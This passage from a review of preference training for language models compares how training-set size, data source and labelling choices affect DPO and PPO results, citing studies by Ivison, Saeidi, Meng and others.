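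Saeidi and colleagues also found that all four losses did best on MT-Bench with 1,000 to 10,000 training pairs, out of the 63,000 available. The extra updates, rather than the extra data itself, may explain the lower scores on larger sets. At a batch size of 8, the full dataset takes nearly 8,000 updates, while 10,000 pairs take 1,250, and Rafailov and colleagues found that quality can peak after a quarter of a run. MT-Bench is also an imprecise measure of the effect of dataset size, since Meng and colleagues found that it separates methods poorly.

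### The effect of the data

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, compared the effect of the algorithm with that of the data. They trained Tülu 2, a 13B model based on Llama 2, with DPO on 14 preference datasets. Scores averaged over six categories of ability ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, compared with 56.8 before preference training. They then compared PPO with DPO on five of the datasets, each cut to at most about 61,000 pairs. PPO did better on all five, but by only 0.7 points on average.

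The 9.5-point range somewhat exaggerates the importance of data. The two lowest scores came from models trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where volunteers vote on pairs of answers. Those models did badly mainly on safety, and without them the range is 4.8 points. Comparing 14 options also tends to produce a wider range than comparing two, though not seven times as wide. The datasets differed in size, prompts, answers and labels, so the comparison doesn't show which of these matters most.

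In a narrower test, Ivison and colleagues compared two equal-sized versions of UltraFeedback. One chose the preferred answers by an overall score, and the other by the average of separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness. Switching from the overall score to the average raised the result from 60.3 to 61.0, so changing how judges' ratings became labels helped as much as PPO did on average. A much larger dataset did not always help much, since HelpSteer's 9,270 pairs gave 58.0 and HH-RLHF's 158,530 gave 58.1.

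Since PPO and DPO differ in more than their losses, the 0.7 points are weak evidence of how far apart two losses would be on the same fixed pairs. Later experiments give more direct evidence that the data matters. Fresh responses raised DPO's win rate by 15 points in Sun and colleagues' work, and the source of the answers made an 11-point difference in the *Humanline* experiments. Meng and colleagues also report significantly better results after switching to a stronger reward model to rank the generated answers.

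Li, too, recommends investing in better data instead of new losses. But the 20-variant study used pairs from the same source for every preference loss, so it did not measure how data quality compares with the other factors Li ranks.
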